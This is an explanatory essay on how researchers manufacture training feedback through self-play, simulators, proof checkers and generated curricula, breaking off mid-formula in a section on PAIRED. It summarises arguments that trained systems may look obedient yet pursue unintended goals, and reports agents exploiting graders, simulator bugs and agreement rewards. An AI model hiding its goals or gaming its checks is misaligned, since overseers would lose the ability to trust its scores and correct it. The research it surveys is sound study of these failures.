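# Manufacturing feedback through simulation, self-play and automated experimentation

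## Scarce feedback and the ways to make more of it

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries something, receives a score, and changes its behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The method has worked best where attempts take few resources and can be scored quickly and reliably, as in board games, formal mathematics and programming. In war, public policy, business strategy and much of science, feedback is rare, slow and often disputed. Researchers have responded by building artificial sources of feedback. Some have programs play against copies of themselves. Others write simulators by hand or train them from data, automate laboratories, run wargames, or have language models stand in for people. It is still unclear how well skills learned this way carry over to the real world. The answer will affect how capable AI systems become and in which fields.

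### How trial-and-error learning works

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns by acting on a system called its *environment*. Most reinforcement learning algorithms share one cycle, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The agent observes the current state of the environment, picks an action, and then observes the next state and a *reward*, a single number indicating how well it is doing. It picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. A *rollout* is one run from start to finish, such as a whole game of chess or one attempt to fix a bug. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, then repeats the cycle. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. This lets a chess program credit a good move long before the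 game ends.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) represents the environment's behaviour as a probability p(·|x, u), the chance of each next state given the current state x and the action u. This probability depends on the environment, not on the policy, and the agent sees only the resulting states and rewards. This makes manufactured feedback possible, because anything that returns a next state and a numerical reward can take the environment's place. The learning algorithm will run whether or not those rewards have much to do with reality.

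### What makes feedback dense or sparse

*Feedback density* is the number of informative, reliable verdicts a learner gets on its actions per unit of time or cost. It depends on how long a verdict takes to arrive, how reliable it is, what each trial costs, and how many independent trials the learner can run. When a machine does the judging, the number of trials can be enormous. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

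Passing a software test comes close to that ideal. A coding agent can run a project's tests in, say, a minute, at almost no cost, and can restart from the same code any number of times. But the results are less trustworthy. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, examines patches that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. It reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could do. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that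 developers on real projects write tests to check one particular change, so they have no reason to allow for every acceptable solution.

Synthesising a new crystal is slower. An attempt might mean mixing powders, heating them for hours or days and measuring the product. Even with an excellent instrument, somebody has to interpret the readings, and a failure may mean either that the recipe was wrong or that no recipe would have worked. Each trial uses up material and furnace time, but the trials are nearly independent, so a bad batch does not spoil the next one. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, notes that validation in scientific discovery can take months, and argues that the time and resources such trials take now hold agents back more than any shortcoming in the learning algorithms.

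Useful feedback on a ten-year industrial policy is hard to get. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman count a national strategy for maximising GDP over a generation among the long-term goals, where nobody can assess a strategy with confidence before carrying it out. Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether a strategy was good; their example from business is Jack Welch, the long-time head of General Electric. Early indicators, such as factories opened or goods exported, don't measure what the policy was meant to achieve. Interest rates, wars and rival countries' policies also affect the outcome, and no one can rerun the decade without the policy. Other countries provide more cases, but those that tried similar policies in the same years shared one world economy, so they are not fully independent trials.

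Over ten years, a machine that ran a one-minute test continuously would produce about five million results. In the same period, a laboratory that finished one crystal a day would produce about 3,650, and the policy would produce a single result that economists will dispute.

Delay can also make useful feedback rarer, as well as later. Suppose that an agent receives its reward only after H steps, and that each step carries some risk of a dead end. Barak and Edelman observe that the chance of a useful signal then shrinks exponentially with H. At a 5 per cent risk per step, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the end, compared with about 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts. Value functions and intermediate rewards reduce the problem where the designer can find good ones. It also helps to be able to return to an earlier state and try something else, which a chess program can do but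 nobody can do with an economy.

Another problem, Yang notes, is that the learner keeps updating its policy from other trials while a slow trial runs, so the slow trial's result comes from an outdated policy. The usual correction weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If fifty updates each raise the probability of a once-rare action by 10%, its weight is 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117, and a few rollouts outweigh all the others. Standard algorithms clip extreme ratios to prevent this, but if they clip all of them, the agent learns nothing from the late results.

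AI progress may also have sped up most on tasks where answers are easy to check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the time reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in 2024. The group cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to verify. Its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they cannot be used to test this.

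### Does reality hit back?

These differences also matter to an argument about the dangers of advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect such AI to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single right answer. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, "reality hits back", and training removes the error in a way that fits with whatever the system already has right. Yudkowsky argues that goals aren't corrected in this way, because very many different goals are internally consistent, and a system can do well on every test its trainers set while its goal departs from their wishes in situations the tests never covered. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet humans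 became intelligent enough to land on the Moon without adopting that aim as their own.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, illustrated the idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Systems trained in different ways therefore move towards the same skills, but this doesn't determine what they use those skills for. Soares imagines a laboratory that trains its systems in video games and simulated environments, finds them easy to direct and willing to let operators remove them from a game, and concludes that the alignment problem was easy. The systems' abilities then extend far beyond those environments, but their obedience does not.

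All of this depends on real-world feedback to correct capabilities, and that correction happens at very uneven rates. Loading a beam exposes a false belief about its strength, but a general can hold a false belief about how a rival state would respond to a blockade for a whole career. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, remarks in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that formal mathematics has a perfect external judge, while macroeconomics, military strategy and running a business have none. He then has an imaginary cynic argue that those fields are a mess with no real progress in fifty years, that armies drop old strategies only after repeated catastrophes, and that markets correct companies by bankrupting them. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks the cynic goes much too far.

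If the cynic is even half right, the pull towards strategic skill is much weaker than the pull towards physics. This doesn't affect the part of Yudkowsky's argument about goals, but it means the resulting system might have goals nobody intended and still be a mediocre strategist.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the forecast that AI systems confined to a data centre could improve themselves into superintelligence in every field. Reed argues that systems get good at what they practise, and that for most tasks no record of practice exists. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money or negotiating, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. A model that learns from such text is like a chess program that has read the commentary but never seen a game. Learning more efficiently does not help when there is no relevant data.

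Reed expects simulation to fail as well. A system with no access to the real task cannot tell whether a better score in a stand-in reflects real improvement, and Reed points to the gap between what software graders accept and what maintainers accept. Reed also argues, more speculatively, that some data exist only once customers, voters or opponents react to what the system does, so no simulator could have used them beforehand. This second argument seems to prove less than Reed needs. A simulator only has to predict reactions well enough to rank one plan above another, which doesn't require containing everyone's preferences, and the accuracy needed will vary by task. The evidence from software is firmer but narrow, since it comes from a field where the graders misled people but better judges were available to expose the problem.

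Those who expect strategic skill despite scarce feedback give two reasons. The first is that a system may not need direct practice. Soares doubts that a system would need explicit training for its most impressive feats, and points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. On that view, skill learned in fields with dense feedback transfers to fields without it. The second is that, even if practice is necessary, a capable system could manufacture the missing feedback. Silver and Sutton maintain that the world is full of usable signals, such as profits, exam results, energy consumption and heart rates. They also propose that the agent build a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, then use it to plan and correct it when its predictions prove wrong. Quintin Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, imagines an AI that runs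 very fast cycles of biological experiments to improve its own bioengineering. Byrnes replies that judgement about which ideas make sense matters at least as much as new data.

An available reward signal may still be sparse. Silver and Sutton suggest measured carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent that works against global warming. Instruments can measure the gas very precisely, but the level would take a long time to reflect one agent's actions and would also reflect everyone else's emissions. For an agent in search of stronger materials, they propose rewards from a materials simulator, which are only as reliable as the simulator. They also concede that earlier agents did not make the jump from simulators, with their closed problems and precise rewards, to an open-ended reality. They expect agents with richer access to the world to manage it, while Reed expects that access to be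 slow and expensive to get. Settling the disagreement requires evidence of how well particular kinds of manufactured feedback carry over to particular tasks.

### Dynamics, judge and tasks

Those kinds have little in common on the surface, so it helps to have one way of taking them apart. Yang's case for world models as go-betweens for agents and the world supplies it. Apart from the agent's own policy, its expected score depends on three things. The *dynamics*, T, determine what happens next after each action. The *judge*, R, determines how good the outcome was. The distribution of *tasks*, G, determines which goals and starting situations the agent practises on, and how often. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

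ρ(π) = E[R(s, g)],

the average score that the judge gives to the final state s, over tasks g from G and rollouts that unfold according to T. A simulator swaps in approximations of T, R and G, and training raises the score under those approximations. Nothing guarantees that the true score rises with it.

The rules of chess fix the dynamics exactly, and checkmate settles the verdict. Only opponents are missing, and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, provided them by playing itself. A software test runs real code, so its dynamics are real too, and the faults that METR and OpenAI found are in the judge. Yang's example for chemistry is a simulation of molecules. The movements of atoms are the dynamics, the judge's criterion is a predicted property such as formation energy, and the tasks are realistic initial conditions. An industrial-policy simulator would need a model of how firms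 and foreign governments react, a measure of national benefit that people accept, and a set of plausible countries and shocks, and economists could contest all three.

Yudkowsky's asymmetry applies to this division too. Observation can correct a model of the dynamics, at least where somebody can run the experiment, and it can correct a judge that predicts something measurable, such as whether a robot picked up the cup. But no amount of data about an economy will show whether GDP was the right thing for the policy to raise. The tasks can also be wrong. Yang warns that simulated environments for computer-using agents do not necessarily resemble what people do with computers every day. An agent could master those environments, with faultless dynamics and a fair judge, and still have practised the wrong work. For each mechanism below, from self-play to simulated societies, we therefore start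 by asking where its dynamics, judge and tasks came from, and who checked them.

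## Learning by playing against copies of oneself

In self-play, a program practises against a current or earlier version of itself. Researchers have used the idea since Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017 and 2018. It is also one of the simplest, because its designers gave it only the rules of each game it played. AlphaZero had several advantages that are rare outside board games, and much of the later research tries to do without them.

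### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure, and each improves the other. In 2018 Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, wrote the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where s is a board position and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The list p gives each possible move a probability of being chosen. The number v estimates the final result for the player about to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so at first both outputs are worthless.

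Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through a tree of positions until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value Q of every move along the path. For each move a in a position s, the tree also stores the number of visits N and the network's original probability P. AlphaZero took this method from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the formula that picks the path. At each step, the program follows the move with the largest value of

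Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The second part is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but that have had few visits, and c sets its size. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. A move with an average value of 0.20, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits scores about 0.26. A move with an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits scores 0.30, so the program tries it next. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, and if it keeps turning out badly, the program goes back to the stronger move.

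After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's first guesses because they take into account positions further down the tree. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move the network rated most probable.

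This makes the search result a useful training target. When a game ends, the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + k‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result. The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts of the result, and −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The term k‖θ‖² discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent overfitting. The improved network then guides the search in new games, which yields better targets, and the cycle repeats.

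The result of a game is little more than one bit of information and arrives only at the end, but the network can use it to learn from every move. For a game of 80 moves, the program stores 80 examples, each containing a position, the search probabilities for that position and the final result. The result is a crude label, since the winner's blunders get as much credit as the winner's best moves. Over millions of games, though, good positions lead to wins more often than bad ones, and v becomes a reliable value function.

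A copy is also an opponent of the right strength. A win or loss against an equal carries a full bit of information. A beginner with a 1% chance of beating a grandmaster gets only about 0.08 bits per game on average, because the result is nearly always the same.

The table gives the 2018 results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues first reported the numbers of chess and shogi games in an early version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The Go figure comes from the later version, as Yamashita pointed out in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (2019).

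| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result against a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Training was quick because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. One chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone.

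### The conditions behind the result

The rules of each game determined exactly what position AlphaZero would reach after a move and what the result of a finished game was. (A successor, MuZero, learned its own model for looking ahead.) AlphaZero could also return freely to any position, which it did 800 times for every move. Each game had two players with completely opposed interests.

The last condition matters because of a result in game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. When two players have opposed interests, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a fair game will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. A program trained only against itself can therefore be prepared for opponents it has never played. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022),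 self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

The resulting skill is narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, although the same algorithm can learn both.

### Hidden information and very large games

In chess, the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In poker, a large bet works as a bluff only if the player also makes such bets with strong hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision therefore depends on what the player would have done with cards they don't hold. A search that only looks for the best move from the current position doesn't account for this dependence.

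Poker programs got round the problem with *regret matching*. After each round, a player works out how much better each action would have done than their actual strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, a player who starts by choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often might meet an opponent who plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors 1, against an average of 0 for the player's strategy. Only scissors has positive regret, so the player switches to playing only scissors, and the opponent soon learns to answer with rock. The two strategies keep cycling, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium, in which each action is played one third of the time.

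Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that getting within ε of equilibrium this way takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so a tenfold improvement may take a hundred times as many rounds. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* extends the method to games with many successive decisions, and helped the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em.

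The strongest poker methods also account for every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identities of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos to play Stratego. It learns by self-play and trains a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples several plausible arrangements and plays out its options under each. To stop its strategy from cycling, the researchers began training with large updates and a strong bias towards caution, and reduced both as training went on. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

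Some games have so many possible actions that random play would almost never discover a sensible strategy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, therefore started by imitating human players. If it had then played only its latest copy, it could have gone in circles, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a *league* of agents. The main agents played against one another and against a growing collection of past versions, most often the ones they had trouble beating. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players.

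Self-play can work without a league or human examples. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play and a reward only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator ran at more than 40 million frames per second.

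Hidden information therefore no longer rules out self-play, even on a very large scale, but a fast, accurate simulator is still essential. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work where somebody can build one. They mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as settings with hidden information, but building the simulator is most of the difficulty in all three.

### When players need each other

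Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and an attack often needs support from another player's units. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA for this game without any human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its results depended on the other players. When six copies of DORA played one agent trained on human games, that agent did extremely badly. When one DORA played six agents trained on human games, DORA underperformed. The copies had apparently settled on conventions that worked among themselves but not with other agents, much as driving on the left works well when everyone does it but is dangerous in a country where everyone drives on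 the right.

More self-play does not solve this. As *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* points out, agents that developed a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained. The remedy in that paper is to keep the agent close to human behaviour. The researchers first train a network to imitate human players, and then reward the agent for doing well while penalising it for departing from the imitation. In the basic form of the method, the probability of an action a is proportional to

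τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is how likely a human would be to take the action, Q(a) is its expected value and λ is the strength of the pull towards human play. If humans choose one action 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, the rarer action must be worth about 3.9λ more before the agent is equally likely to choose it. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a very small one gives ordinary self-play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

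This looks like a good solution where there are plenty of human games to imitate, as in online Diplomacy, which has tens of thousands. There are far fewer records of how governments behave in, say, a naval blockade, so self-play there might produce a strategy that works only against other copies of the program.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses even in Go, which meets all the conditions that AlphaZero had. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until it was too late. A stronger version of the attack worked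 even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, so deeper search was not enough to fix the problem. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of ring positions to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 simulations per move. Another found a new trick that did not involve rings, and won 91% against the December 2023 version at a much lower search setting.
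- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did help. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
- They also replaced KataGo's network with a different design, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. An attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

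Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that always faces an equally strong opponent that plays the same way may never explore certain positions. Go's dynamics and judge are exact, so the fault probably lies in the tasks, which are the positions that the copies happen to reach. The guarantee from game theory applies to a true equilibrium, and training on those positions does not necessarily produce one.

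All three defences made attacks harder. Blocking any particular attack took little computing power, but attacks that nobody had thought of yet were difficult to block. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attackers, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but they did not test either.

The Go results also make the Stratego victory less reassuring. Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos without finding a weakness that could be exploited reliably, but Go programs had been beating professionals for six years before anyone trained an opponent to expose the ring weakness. A general planning to rely on such a system would want to know how it performs against an enemy that has practised against a copy of it.

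### Language models that set their own problems

Most useful tasks have no opponent to supply challenges of the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by having a language model act as both a *proposer*, which writes problems, and a *solver*, which tries to answer them. The proposer receives a higher reward when its problems are hard for the solver, which should produce an automatic curriculum.

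These systems differ mainly in how answers are judged. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that *SPADE* (2026) summarises, a single model acts as both proposer and solver. It writes short programs, then works out a program's output, its input or the program itself. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − r. R-Zero, also from 2025, has no outside judge. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and rewards the proposer most when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer. SPIRAL keeps the opponent and the perfect judge by having language models play simple games such as noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker.

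All three papers reported gains on tests outside the training tasks. Absolute Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests by about 15 percentage points, although the model had trained only on programming. R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by about 6.5 points. SPIRAL reported an 8.6% improvement in mathematics from training on the three-card poker alone. These results are encouraging, but the starting models were small and had not yet been through much reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from making better use of abilities the models already had.

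*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) provides better evidence that the proposer helps. Its judge is a standard program for solving optimisation problems, such as scheduling deliveries at the lowest cost. The trained system averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks. The average fell to 75.1% when the researchers left the proposer untrained, and to 69.1% when they left the solver untrained. Rewarding the solver only for completely correct answers gave 68.0%, so more detailed verdicts seem to matter too.

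Self-play loops often break down. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using a four-billion-parameter model that invented small Python programs and predicted their output. They varied two parts of the system. One was a *gate* that let a problem into the training set only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The other was the solver's reward, which depended either on the true output or on how many of the solver's 16 attempts agreed with one another.

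Before training, the model was right about 14% of the time. With the gate in place, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when agreement was the only reward. Without the gate, it fell below 1% in every version. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. A solver rewarded for true answers failed because the training set filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run, which left it nothing reliable to learn from.

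When the solver was rewarded for agreement, giving the proposer access to the true outputs made the collapse come sooner. The proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for all 16 attempts to agree.

The damage could also stay hidden for a while from anyone watching only the test scores. When the gate let through 5% of bad problems, the solver's reward during training began to drift away from its real accuracy, but its test scores barely changed. Test accuracy was still about 65% when the gate let through 20% of bad problems, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%.

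Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. Solvers rewarded for true answers held steady without a gate, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. This helps explain why AlphaZero did not have the same trouble. The rules of chess exclude meaningless positions, as a gate does, and also determine the result of each game. However, the experiments used one small model and two closely related tasks, and other systems may fail in other ways.

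A good gate prevents collapse, but the model can still stop improving. In the same study, the model improved quickly for about 160 training steps, then more slowly until step 440, after which it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were both valid and suitably difficult. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a method called R-Few that shows the proposer a few human-written examples. The examples delay the plateau but also shift the problems towards topics that humans chose.

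The loops are hardest to sustain for open-ended tasks such as writing or giving advice, where no program can check the answer. *G-Zero* (2026) tried to do without a checker by rewarding the proposer for hints that changed the other model's answers. Two rounds worked, but an exploratory third round collapsed. The answers had become so short that the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidates, and the researchers suspect that the proposer had found odd hints that had a large effect but no useful content. A language model can grade the answers instead, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains this judge together with the other two roles. However, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that a learned judge can only reward what it can recognise, and concludes that loops normally collapse when either the gate or the link between reward and reality fails. It is hard to see what the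 gate or the link would be for business strategy or foreign policy.

### Proof checkers as judges

Self-generated practice has come closer to the conditions of chess in mathematics than in any other field. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It can check a step almost at once, and a failed attempt does no harm because the program can go back to any earlier point in the proof.

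AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that learned from a proof checker at a very large scale, treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a step in the proof. A network suggests steps and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores them. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score.

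AlphaProof had no opponent, so it needed another source of suitable problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, which produced some 80 million formal versions. For the hardest Olympiad problems, the system also generated large numbers of variations on each problem and practised on those, which took up to three days. Some of the language model's translations were inaccurate, but a mistranslated problem can still be a good exercise. A mistranslation at the competition would have been a serious error, so experts translated the competition problems by hand. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

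By late 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems, and some of the main proofs had Lean versions. It is unclear how much of that ability came from proof-checker feedback. A Lean proof shows that the result is right, but not how the model learned to find it. The model may have trained on millions of Lean proofs, as AlphaProof did. It may also have learned from problems with known answers, or from another model's assessment of its written arguments, with the Lean version coming afterwards.

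There is some evidence that a checker is not always needed. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language. Checkers may still have played a part in their training. DeepMind described the checker's role in AlphaProof in detail, but the later results came largely from general-purpose models, and public accounts of their training are not enough to separate any checker's contribution from everything else.

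If the ability came mainly from exact checking, there is less reason to expect similar progress in other fields that have no equivalent of Lean. If it came mainly from looser feedback, such as one model grading another's reasoning, those methods might carry over to fields where people can recognise a good argument but cannot verify it mechanically.

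## Generated environments and automatic curricula

A learner needs many tasks to practise on, as well as a reliable judge. In self-play, each new version of the opponent poses new problems, and AlphaProof had tens of millions of formal statements to work on. In other settings, researchers now often write programs that generate tasks and the worlds in which they take place, and that choose which tasks the learner attempts next. An *automatic curriculum* is a sequence of tasks that an algorithm adjusts to the learner's ability. Each task should be hard enough to teach something, but not so hard that the learner always fails.

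### Memorising a fixed environment

An agent that always trains in the same environment can score well by memorising it. If the first level of a video game never changes, the agent can learn to jump after exactly 40 steps without learning to recognise a gap. Its score rises as it would if it were learning the game properly, so researchers can't detect the problem from the training results.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how the number of training levels affects an agent's performance on new ones. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI in which a program builds each level at random. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps in total. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the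 gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised scores on the training levels too. The researchers think that a wide range of levels acts as a curriculum in itself.

In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and went back to the first level after any failure. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on the older Atari benchmark works in roughly the same way, so good Atari scores may have reflected a lot of memorisation.

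The figure of 10,000 applies to simple games, one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training. It is the number needed to handle new levels of the same game, and handling a new game is much harder.

### Choosing the next task

The simplest way to generate tasks is to vary them at random. A designer lists the features that can change, such as the positions of walls, and a program picks random values for them. Roboticists call this *domain randomisation*. It takes little effort, but the tasks don't become harder as the agent improves. Random draws also seldom produce much structure, so blocks scattered across a grid almost never form a maze.

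Another option is to choose tasks by *learning progress*. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe an earlier method in which a teacher program picks the tasks where the agent's learning curve is steepest. Suppose an agent's success rate has recently gone from 20% to 35% on one task, from 97% to 98% on another, and stayed at zero on a third. The teacher would choose the first task, because the agent has nearly mastered the second and is making no progress on the third. To measure progress, though, the teacher needs repeated results on the same or similar tasks.

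Wang and colleagues' own system, POET, creates new tasks as it goes along. Its agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulator, and its tasks are obstacle courses. It starts with one agent on flat ground, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes altered copies of courses that an agent can already get through. It keeps a copy only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as a solution, and it favours copies that differ most from earlier courses.
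2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses, and replaces an agent if another one does better.

POET produced and solved courses with wide gaps, high stumps and rugged ground. The researchers then trained new agents directly on three of these courses, and the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk as far as a difficult obstacle and stop, because falling lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost none. Gradually raising the difficulty to reach the same courses did not work either. The skills that helped had often come from courses that did not look like steps towards the final one, which is a good reason to explore many tasks at once. But POET could vary only five features, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps, and its designers had set a maximum for each. *Enhanced POET*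 (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

Competition can also produce a curriculum. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents received no reward for using objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers started climbing in with ramps after another 75 million games, and the hiders started locking the ramps away in advance after 10 million more.

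The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box. The seekers could do this only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on an object they were holding. This is an example of *simulator exploitation*, and the hiders then spent part of their training learning to stop a move that is impossible in reality.

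Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned general skills from hide-and-seek by training them further on tests of memory, navigation and construction. On several of these, they learned faster or ended up performing better than agents that had not been trained on hide-and-seek, but the researchers called the differences "not drastic".

### Choosing tasks by regret

Many useful tasks aren't contests, but a designer can still create an opponent by training one network to build environments for another. If the builder earns a reward whenever the agent fails, it has an easy way to win: it can wall off the exit from every maze. This approach is called *minimax* training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved the problem by adding a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the agent they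 want to train is the *protagonist* and the other is the *antagonist*. The builder's reward is the protagonist's *regret*,

regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist),

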